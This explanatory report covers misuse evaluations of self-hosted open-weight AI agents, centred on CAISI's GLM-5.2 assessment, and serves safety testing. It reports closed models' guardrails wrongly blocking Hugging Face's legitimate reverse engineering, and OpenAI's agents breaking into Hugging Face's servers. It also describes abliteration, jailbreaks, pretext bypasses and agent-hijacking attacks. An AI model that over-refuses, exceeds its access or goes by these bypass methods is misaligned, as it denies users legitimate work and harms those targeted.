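# Misuse evaluation of locally hosted open-weight AI models run as agents

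## What does a misuse evaluation of a locally run AI agent test?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude runs on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and users reach it only through an interface. A misuse evaluation tests what harm a person could deliberately do with a model. An open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware as an agent, with software that executes the model's commands and returns the results to it over many steps. A misuse evaluation of such an agent tests a tool that no company operates.

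People have ordinary reasons to run models this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists several: no data returns to the provider, the user can adapt the model to a task, and nobody can change or retire it without the user's consent. AISI adds that the same openness rules out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and disrupt misuse. Most published tests of open-weight agents, including AISI's, concern cyberattack, and AISI warns against drawing inferences from them about other capabilities.

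### The parts of a self-hosted agent

A weights file needs other software to run. An inference program loads the file into memory and uses it to turn input text into output text, and an agent scaffold connects that output to tools. A person sets the goal. *Using Codex CLI with gpt-oss:120b on an NVIDIA DGX Spark via Tailscale* (Willison, 2025) describes a working example. Willison ran the gpt-oss-120b weights on his own NVIDIA machine, with Ollama as the inference program. The scaffold was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which he could use from a laptop anywhere in the world. He had it build a clone of Space Invaders. Such a system is self-hosted (or locally hosted), meaning that it runs on hardware the user controls, whether owned or rented, with no model provider in between.

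OpenAI wrote Codex CLI, but the scaffold doesn't depend on OpenAI's servers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the address it sends requests to is a setting. Any server that accepts the same request format will work. An evaluator therefore always tests a model and a scaffold together, and a different scaffold can change the score.

Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold*, which defines the scaffold as the control loop, the tool definitions, state management, and the strategy for deciding what text the model receives at each step. The agents differed a good deal (one gave the model no tools to call and another gave it 37), but seven of the 13 relied mainly on the same simple loop, which goes back to *ReAct* (2022). In this loop, the model produces reasoning and a proposed action, the scaffold carries out the action,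 and the model receives the result.

### One bug, three turns of the loop

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built Ark, a small agent for teaching with an 18-line central loop. One of its test tasks is to fix an off-by-one error in the code that divides a toy online shop's product catalogue into pages. The instruction describes the fault as a bug report would, without naming the file that contains it. Six of Ark's ten test runs followed the same order of steps, which for this bug is as follows.

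In the first turn, the scaffold sends the model the bug report and a system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, including the available tools and the required reply format. The model outputs a line of reasoning and the name of the tool that lists files. This text has no effect on the computer until the scaffold reads it, runs the listing and stores the result.

The model retains nothing between calls, so for the second turn the scaffold sends the instructions and the bug report again, this time with the list of files. The model outputs a request to read the file that handles the catalogue. The scaffold reads the file and stores its contents too.

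In the third turn, the prompt includes the faulty code, and the model writes a patch, which is a line-by-line correction. The scaffold checks that the patch is well formed, shows it to the user for approval, applies it to a copy of the project and runs the project's tests. The tests pass and the job ends. With the closed-weight model gpt-5.4-mini, Ark's run on this bug took 18 seconds and used six tool calls and 2,430 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

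A simulated cyberattack runs through the same loop of proposal, execution and result as a harmless task, but with different tools and far more turns. Bolin mentions that even an ordinary coding request could involve hundreds of tool calls. Ark's precautions, such as the request for approval and the confinement to a copied folder, are a few lines of the scaffold's code, and whoever runs the scaffold can delete them.

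In one of Ark's failures, the patch for a bug passed every test the agent could see but failed a hidden test. Evaluators need an outcome check that the agent can't access, because a plausible final message or a pass on the visible tests is weak evidence that the job is done.

### Where the model runs, and which safeguards reach it

Safeguards against misuse come in two main kinds. A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, chiefly the habit of refusing harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is a protection that the host runs around the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs, an identity check, monitoring, or a ban. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same two terms and adds data-level measures, which act on what the model learns from in the first place. (Usage varies. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly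 capable open-weight AI systems* refers to filters around a model as "scaffolding-based" defences, which have nothing to do with agent scaffolds.)

Which safeguards apply depends on who operates the computer.

| Where the model runs | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API (its paid interface for programs) | Refusal training, in weights that users never hold | Filters, account checks, monitoring and bans, all under the developer's control | The developer |
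| A third-party host | Refusal training, in whichever version the host offers | Whatever the host chooses to run | The host, for its own service only |
| Hardware the user controls | Refusal training, until the user removes it | None that the user cannot switch off | Nobody |

The middle row covers a wide range of practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, separate dedicated model hosts from general cloud services that rent out computers. A dedicated host knows which model it is running, so the model's developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host. A customer who rents a bare machine and installs the weights on it belongs in the bottom row for the purposes of safeguards.

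On that bottom row, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can trivially disable any filter that ships alongside the weights. Refusals are somewhat harder to remove because that means altering the model, but the paper argues that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Often someone else has already removed the refusals. Searching Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, for "abliterated", a common label for copies that seldom refuse, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

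The top row is not secure. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers bypass model safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. But the operator of a closed model can still act after misuse, for example by banning accounts, which a self-hosted model does not have. Anthropic found accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News reports that it banned them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

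### Capability, willingness and uplift

An evaluation can measure three different quantities, and a result for one of them says little about the others.

Capability is whether the system can do the task at all. AISI measures it for cyberattack with 70 short tasks, at five attempts per task, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. A capability score is best read as a minimum because it depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or extra attempts. Valente's agent is a small-scale example. Its model sometimes produced patches for files it had never read, so he added an instruction to read each file first, and the system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 over the project. AISI made no special elicitation effort for the open-weight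 models and says its figures probably underestimate their capability slightly.

Willingness is whether the model goes along with a request or refuses it. A model can refuse a task it is able to do, as happened in the summer of 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but CBS News reports that their guardrails wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. A test that counted those refusals as failures would have scored some of the most capable models available as poor at reverse engineering, even though it had measured only their willingness to do it.

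Small models are often the opposite, willing but incapable. Valente first tried Ark with two open-weight Qwen models on local hardware but dropped them because they struggled to follow the required reply format and produce reliable patches. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, observes that a model that cannot produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities.

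For a self-hosted model, willingness is a less durable measurement than capability, because it describes the model as the developer published it, and the user can change the model. The published model may also rarely refuse. AISI met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, mostly in reverse engineering, and got past them by retrying a few times. Refusal rates still matter for users who would not bother to alter the model, but an evaluator can learn very little from them about a determined attacker, for whom the model's capability is the better guide.

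Uplift is how much more a given person achieves with the model than without it. Suppose a novice completes two tasks out of ten with a search engine and six with an agent, while a professional completes nine either way. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but its uplift is four tasks for the novice and zero for the professional. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group, which makes it slower and more expensive than running an agent on a set of tasks, and AISI's cyber tests do not attempt it. The gap between capability and uplift should narrow with a highly autonomous agent, because a novice who can hand over the task gets most of what the agent can do. But someone still has to set the system up, choose a target and notice when the agent has gone wrong, so a capability score cannot fully replace a measurement of uplift.

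### From a score to a risk

Absolute risk is the whole of the harm to expect from a given kind of misuse when a model is available. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this difference and applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made it much easier for non-experts to produce pictures of a specific person. The assessment of vulnerability searches dates from February 2024 and describes the models of that time, so it needs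 to be repeated for agents that can carry out long stretches of an attack on their own.

Marginal risk depends heavily on which existing tools the baseline includes. A new open-weight agent may add a great deal of risk compared with search engines alone, but little if people can already download an agent nearly as good. Both answers can be correct, but the second can mislead, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can greatly raise the absolute risk even if no single release has a large marginal risk.

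To estimate either kind of risk from a test score, an evaluator needs a threat model that specifies at least the actor, the actor's skill and budget, the target and the target's defences. An individual hacker and a state agency will use the same weights differently. Skill and budget determine whether an actor can use published weights at all. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs so much computing power that many researchers cannot run it, but also notes that a convenient interface lets malicious people with little computer literacy use a model.

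Tests usually hold most of these links fixed. AISI's cyber ranges contain deliberate vulnerabilities, the agent starts with network access, and there are no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off an alarm. A high score in such a range is good evidence about weakly defended networks but much weaker evidence about a bank's network. Earlier studies also left links out. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against their framework and found that six had an incomplete risk analysis. They considered these studies insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though not wrong.

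### Why release is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

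Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot recall, patch or monitor the copies. The developer can ask Hugging Face and similar sites to stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on directly, as Kapoor and colleagues note. A corrected version replaces the old one only for users who want the correction, and a model on private hardware sends nothing back to the developer. AISI still expects stopping downloads to slow the spread, and a safer successor can make a harmful model obsolete sooner.

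The developer of a closed model can release it, observe how people misuse it and keep tightening the safeguards. With open weights, most of that learning has to happen before publication, and the test has to cover both the model the developer intends to publish and whatever a capable adversary could turn it into. AISI therefore ranks audits with full access to the weights, in which the auditors fine-tune the model for harmful use, as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risk of open-weight models. The other is filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

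## How does testing self-hosted weights differ from testing a model behind an API?

An evaluator who has the weights can build and test the same system that a self-hosting user would build. With only an API, the evaluator tests the model together with everything its host runs around it, and often cannot tell which part produced a result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the standards agency NIST, used both methods in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 itself and queried closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud services.

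### How CAISI set up the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and installed it on its own cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 processors. It sent nothing to Z.ai's API or to the other companies that host the model for paying customers.

CAISI then chose to run the weights in 8-bit form instead of the original 16-bit form, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up, but it can make a model slightly worse. For the other settings, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations. These included the system prompt, the length of text the model can take in, the amount of reasoning it does before answering, and temperature and top-p, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. Small choices like these can change a score. For example,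 GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics.

An evaluator who runs a model can also make mistakes in running it and attribute their effects to the model. To check for such mistakes, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The match is good evidence that the inference program worked and that quantization had little effect on performance. It is weaker evidence about long agent runs, because both benchmarks use short-answer questions. A server that garbled some of the model's tool calls could still return correct answers to mathematics problems.

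For most of the agentic tests, CAISI ran every model with the same standard ReAct agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software. It works in a simple loop: the model proposes an action, the software executes it, and the model receives the result.

### How CAISI counted tokens

An agent can go on working for as long as someone lets it, so a test needs a stopping point. CAISI set the limit at 1 million weighted tokens per task for two of its benchmarks (one of hacking puzzles, one of translating programs between languages) and at 500,000 for a third, on fixing bugs. The formula is:

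weighted tokens = 1.00 × output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is the text the model writes. Total input counts a token every time the scaffold sends it to the model, while unique input counts it only once. The two differ greatly because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn. A new input token counts as 25% of an output token the first time the model reads it (23% for unique input plus 2% for total input) and 2% each time after that. CAISI gives no reason for these weights, but they roughly follow the pricing of commercial APIs, which usually charge most for output and offer a large discount on text the server has just processed.

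Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens. At each turn the model writes 500 tokens and the tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. The prompt is 4,000 tokens long at the second turn and 200,000 at the hundredth. After 100 turns the sum is as follows, if the model's own earlier text counts as input once the scaffold sends it back:

| | Tokens | Weight | Weighted tokens |
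|---|---|---|---|
| Output (100 × 500) | 50,000 | 100% | 50,000 |
| Unique input (everything in the last prompt) | 200,000 | 23% | 46,000 |
| Total input (2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000) | 10,100,000 | 2% | 202,000 |
| Sum | | | 298,000 |

More than 10 million tokens have passed through the model, but the run has used less than a third of a budget of 1 million. Resending the history already uses more of the budget than anything else, and its total grows with the square of the number of turns. In this example, a budget of 500,000 lasts for 135 turns and a budget of 1 million lasts for 200, so doubling the budget allows only about 50% more turns.

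Weighted tokens let CAISI compare the effort of closed models, which have a price per token, with that of a model it runs on its own servers, which has no such price. For ExploitBench, its main test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), CAISI instead allowed each model 300 messages per task, whatever their length, which favours models that write long messages.

### What the safeguard tests found

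CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with cyberattack in two quite different ways, and the results point in opposite directions.

One CAISI test used 30 written requests, each calling for a single reply, on planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Much security work has legitimate uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained, because a model may answer a jailbroken request without providing anything useful. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

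The other test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it began to refuse or block further work, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

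CAISI's explanation is that the model's safeguards respond to overtly malicious framing, which the ExploitBench tasks lack, so the tasks resemble ordinary security research. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that very basic pretexts, such as claiming to be protecting one's own company, were enough to get past the refusals. But CAISI's two tests also differ in format, since one calls for a single reply and the other for a long series of tool calls. Running the same exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose would show whether framing or format explains the difference, but CAISI reports no such test.

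Ten tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks were independent, a model that refused about a quarter of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of refusing none out of ten. This hardly changes the conclusion for an attacker, because refusing one task in four is a minor obstacle to someone who can rephrase the request and try again.

CAISI also asked the models a set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how detailed their replies were, but did not check accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

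### Why the results are a lower bound

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals intact, although it notes that open-weight models are vulnerable to "abliteration" and other ways of removing refusals. It therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound. They measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone, but a person who holds the weights can prompt the model and also alter it.

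How much the bound leaves out depends on the task. It leaves out a great deal on the openly malicious requests, because GLM-5.2 refused most of them and a copy with refusals removed might answer nearly all. On exploit development, removing refusals would probably change little, because GLM-5.2 refused none of those tasks. The same reasoning applies to CAISI's capability tests, which also ran GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered its ExploitBench score. An attacker could still raise that score by other means, such as further training on exploits or a better scaffold.

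Testing a model only with its safeguards in place misses what *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) calls the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between that model and a copy modified to remove the safeguards. The paper measured the gap for cyber and biochemical capabilities in two older open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it widens as models get larger. That makes intuitive sense, because a small model has little dangerous ability for its refusals to hide. GLM-5.2 is larger than any model in the study, but it also belongs to a later generation with different training, so the trend is a reason to measure its gap but cannot replace the measurement. Anthropic tested an abliterated version of the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns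 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries out the outsider's task instead of its user's. This differs from misuse by the user, because here the user is the victim. It is still relevant to self-hosting because a company that runs its own agent has no provider to screen incoming text.

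CAISI ran the test in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. It selected the best attack for each combination on one set of cases and measured the success rate on another, so that lucky results during selection would not inflate the measured rate. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

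Public attacks are a weak test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, and CAISI describes the result cautiously. Self-hosting also gives attackers more attempts. Someone who wants to hijack a company's GLM-5.2 agent can download the same weights and practice in private for as long as they like, whereas practice attacks on a closed model pass through its provider's servers.

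### Which comparison answers which question

CAISI ran the closed models in two configurations. For the capability tests, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, it used GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus as publicly available, with those safeguards on, including any classifiers the developer had set up for particular subjects. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards in any test, to match a self-hosted copy.

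Each configuration suits the question it is used to answer, though the treatment may look uneven. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, so Opus 4.8 is clearly more capable at this task. The score is the share of possible steps towards control of the program that the model achieved. These scores do not measure which model would be more useful to a criminal, because a criminal with an ordinary Opus account also gets the filters. If the filters stop the work early on, GLM-5.2 is more useful.

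| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model | In CAISI's assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is more capable? | System-level safeguards off | As published | Yes, in the capability tests |
| What does each give someone who only writes prompts? | Public version, safeguards on | As published, no filters added | Yes, in the safeguard tests |
| Which developer trained refusals more effectively? | System-level safeguards off | As published | No |
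| What could a determined attacker get? | Public version, under sustained attack | Refusal-removed version, with further training if it helps | No |

The American models answered fewer of the sensitive biological questions than GLM-5.2, but they had their classifiers running and GLM-5.2 had none. The difference could come from the training, the classifiers or both. Someone deciding which model a misuser would find more helpful doesn't need to know the cause, but it matters a great deal for judging whether Z.ai could close the gap by training better refusals.

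The fourth comparison is the most relevant to serious misuse and the hardest to make fairly, because the evaluator has to decide how much effort an attacker would put into each route. Someone who alters an open-weight model only has to do it once and can share the result with everyone, while a closed model's developer can undo an attacker's work on its filters with an update.

This sort of capability comparison also depends on the developer's cooperation, since outsiders cannot switch off a closed model's filters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives an example of testing without that cooperation, citing TechCrunch's account of tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, so the model's capability at cyberattack has to be judged from another source.

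### What an API test says about a self-hosted copy

SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of the tasks on offensive cyber operations or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. The results most likely differ because the tasks differed. SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's finding on exploit development, where the requests also lacked a stated bad purpose.

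The Next Web does not say how SaferAI accessed the model, which partly determines what the result shows about a self-hosted copy. SaferAI may have used Z.ai's public API, the obvious route for an evaluator without many GPUs. Z.ai could then have placed a filter or extra instructions between SaferAI's requests and the weights. A refusal might come from the weights or from these additions, and only a refusal that comes from the weights would remain when someone downloads the model. But if GLM-5.2 helped with a task despite any additions, a copy without them would very probably help too, so a result of zero refusals carries over to self-hosted copies in a way that a result of many refusals would not have.

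If an agent completes a task through a host's API, the published weights are capable of it, provided the host really serves those weights, but a failure may be the host's fault. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or other hosts may give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied how much hosts differ. They used logs and measurements from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, which compares hosts and routes customers' requests to them. It listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for the same model tended to cluster around the developer's official price, but speed, reliability, input limits and error handling varied more. The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of host matters.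 They do not claim to have measured whether the answers were equally good.

These differences can spoil a test of an agent. A short chat fits within any host's input limit, but the agent in the example above has a history of 200,000 tokens by its hundredth turn, and a host with a lower limit would cut the history or end the run. A host that returns an empty error message can leave the scaffold unable to recover. In either case, the evaluator would record a failure that the model didn't cause. Li and colleagues therefore define a hosted model as a service whose identity includes its provider and the time of measurement, and they require any claim about released weights to be backed by evidence about those exact weights. By this standard, a test through Z.ai's API supports claims about Z.ai's service during the weeks of the test, while CAISI's test supports claims about the weights file it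 tested.

An API test is still the right method for some questions. Few people can run a model as large as GLM-5.2 themselves, and an API test evaluates the version that a host's users get. Running the same tasks on a host's API and on a self-hosted copy would also show how much protection the host's safeguards add. Neither CAISI nor SaferAI appears to have made this comparison for GLM-5.2.

### What the evaluator controls

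| | Model behind an API | Weights on hardware the evaluator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The host chooses it and can change it without changing the name | An exact file that the evaluator can keep |
| Precision | The host chooses it and may not disclose it | The evaluator chooses it (8-bit in CAISI's test) |
| Sampling | Whatever settings the API offers | Every setting |
| Safeguards | Whatever the host runs, unless it agrees to switch filters off | Those trained into the weights, which the evaluator can keep, remove or add to |
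| Logs | The host can keep a record of every request and act on it | Only the evaluator has them |
| Repeatability | Until the host changes or retires the model | For as long as someone keeps the file, though single answers still vary by chance |
| Access to internals | Usually none beyond the text, which may omit the model's reasoning | The weights, the calculations inside the model and all of its reasoning text |

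Who holds the logs matters to both evaluators and attackers. CAISI's private test questions for GLM-5.2 stayed on servers it controlled, while its questions for closed models passed through other companies' systems. An evaluator who sends hundreds of malicious requests to a commercial API may also lose the account, unless the company knows about the test. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally has the same privacy as CAISI, as Axios also notes.

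Visible reasoning can alter the result of a safeguard test. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, found that Opus 4.8 did better than those three open-weight models. One reason given for the gap was what the models' thinking traces exposed. A model may write part of a harmful answer in its reasoning and then refuse in its final reply. A self-hosting user can read all of that reasoning, so an evaluator who grades only the final reply could record a refusal even though the user got some of what they wanted.

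The main practical advantage of having the weights is that others can test exactly the same model. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a second self-hosted test, which the AI security company Irregular ran using its own three sets of tasks. GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained technical problems, including some that required several steps of exploitation. It often got through the early stages of the multi-stage attack scenarios but completed none of them, and it made only partial progress in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular placed the model's overall cyber capability in a similar range to that of three closed models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the closest match in CAISI's cyber results. The agreement is more convincing because the two organisations used different tasks. Had they disagreed, either could have run the other's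 tasks on the same weights to find out why. With a closed model, they would first have had to rule out a change to the service between their tests.

Evaluators can also run a frozen model on tests written after its release. An evaluator who writes a harder benchmark in 2027, for example, can run GLM-5.2 on it for comparison, and can try new elicitation methods on the old weights to see whether the first test underestimated the model's capabilities. Besides the weights, the later evaluator needs to know the precision, sampling settings, scaffold and budget used in the first test, most of which CAISI published.

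Evaluators who hold the weights also have to choose which configuration to test. A hosted service comes in one configuration at a time, while users can run a downloaded model in many different ways. CAISI tested unaltered 8-bit weights on data-centre hardware, with a standard agent and fixed budgets. Its scores are good evidence of what a well-equipped user gets with little extra effort. They probably overstate what someone gets from a heavily compressed copy on a single graphics card, and understate what a skilled team could get by improving the scaffold and letting the agent run for longer.

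## How much do the scaffold and the token budget change the result?

Changing only the scaffold can move an agent's score by more than upgrading the model does. In each of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, an agent must reproduce a known software vulnerability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the public leaderboard lists the open-weight model GLM-5.1 at 68.7% in a run that Z.ai submitted with Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.0% for the same model in Tencent's own scaffold, which divides the work among several specialised agents. When Tencent kept that scaffold and replaced GLM-5.1 with its successor, GLM-5.2, the score rose by only 0.8 points. The security company NSFOCUS claims 93.63% for GLM-5.2 in a different scaffold.

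These companies were testing their own products, and their runs may also differ in token budget and in how much help the prompt gives. noze reports that GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym, in one fixed scaffold, rose from 3.45% at the level with the least context to 17.12% at the level with the most. NSFOCUS also wrote the methods of its red team (staff who attack systems to test them) into its scaffold, so its score partly reflects expertise that a novice would not get by downloading GLM-5.2's weights.

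### What each part of a scaffold contributes

The tools in a scaffold limit what a model can do. Without a terminal, for example, a model can write an exploit but can't test it. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* ran ten models on 200 hacking challenges in an environment with more than 100 security tools preinstalled, and found that tooling and the choice of model mattered most to performance. Tools can also lower a score if the model misunderstands them. TrustedSec, a security firm that tested self-hosted models, calls its pass rates a lower bound because better tool descriptions would probably have raised them, particularly for models that knew the right attack but got the format of the tool call wrong. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, adds that developers may have trained a model on particular conventions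 for using tools, so a scaffold with different conventions will suit it badly. A standard agent, like the one CAISI used for every model, may therefore suit some models better than others.

The scaffold also manages memory. It can resend the whole history until the history outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Summarising the older turns lets the run continue, but the summary may leave out a password that the agent found 50 turns ago and now needs.

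A scaffold can also organise the planning, either by having the model write a plan and showing it that plan at every turn, or by fixing the order of the steps in advance. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for simulated attacks on networks, cites earlier findings that added structure helped smaller models on tasks spanning several machines, while the strongest models do well with a minimal scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results with a similar pattern in coding. The older GPT-4o resolved 23.2% of tasks in a scaffold that let it choose its own steps and 38.8% in Agentless, a deliberately narrow one. The much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three scaffolds. However, a fixed sequence of steps rules out any route that its designer did not foresee.

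This matters for self-hosting because many users can only run small models. SRLabs, a security research company, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a Mac laptop to look for security flaws in two apps. It reported about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6, but SRLabs adds that this took the right scaffolding. (A similar number of findings doesn't show that they were equally correct or equally serious.)

A scaffold can retry a single step or the whole task. Within a run, it can retry a step when a tool call is malformed or a connection drops, so that one misplaced bracket doesn't end the attempt. But automatic retries can also use up the budget on a command that will never work. The scaffold can also abandon the attempt and start over. It then needs a way to choose among the results, such as a vote, a second model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer, and a bad judge can discard the only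 correct attempt.

A checker can also give feedback during the run. If it reports that an answer is wrong, the agent can keep working. Without that feedback, the agent may treat the wrong answer as final and stop. But if the checker confirms things that a real target would never reveal, the test overstates what an attacker could do.

### Same model, different scaffold

The clearest evidence comes from tests that change the scaffold and nothing else. The security vendor Hacktron measured how many known flaws an agent found in a software project. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in Hacktron's own scaffold and 49% in OpenAI's Codex. Two open-weight models in Hacktron's scaffold, DeepSeek V4 at 69% and GLM-5.2 at 60%, beat GPT-5.5 in Codex. The scaffold did not suit every model equally: Opus 4.8 scored only 46% in it, well below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at 77%. Hacktron has an obvious interest in the result,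 but independent work on coding also finds large gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a difference of 15 percentage points for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on one benchmark of bug fixes. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

Graphistry, which sells security-analysis software, tested agents on 59 security-investigation tasks. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28, the best result for an open-weight model, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own scaffold, Louie.ai. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, the seven extra tasks can't be credited to Louie.ai alone. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) has the same problem. On finding one type of access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 with only a prompt scored 39% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws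 and false alarms, while Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored 53–61%.

Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three open-source scaffolds on investment-banking tasks and found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a substantial effect on running time. The difference in quality may be small because all three scaffolds were general-purpose agents, whereas the largest gaps above are between a general-purpose agent and one built for the task.

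A change of scaffold may also have contributed to very different results in two studies at RAND, an American research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, only half the participants had AI chatbots. The chatbots generally gave them no statistically significant uplift in completing an attack from start to finish, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried the same challenges with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the earlier study had eight hours.

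The models were closed, so the result is not direct evidence about open weights. They were also newer than those in the first study, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Rerunning the newer models as chatbots, with a person typing in the commands, would separate the two causes. The retest was also not another uplift study with a control group. The RAND team used prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, intervened only when a process hung, and inferred what novices could do from how little help the agent needed. That inference is reasonable for people who can install Claude Code, but a self-hosting novice would also have to get a suitable model running.

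### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an agent has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

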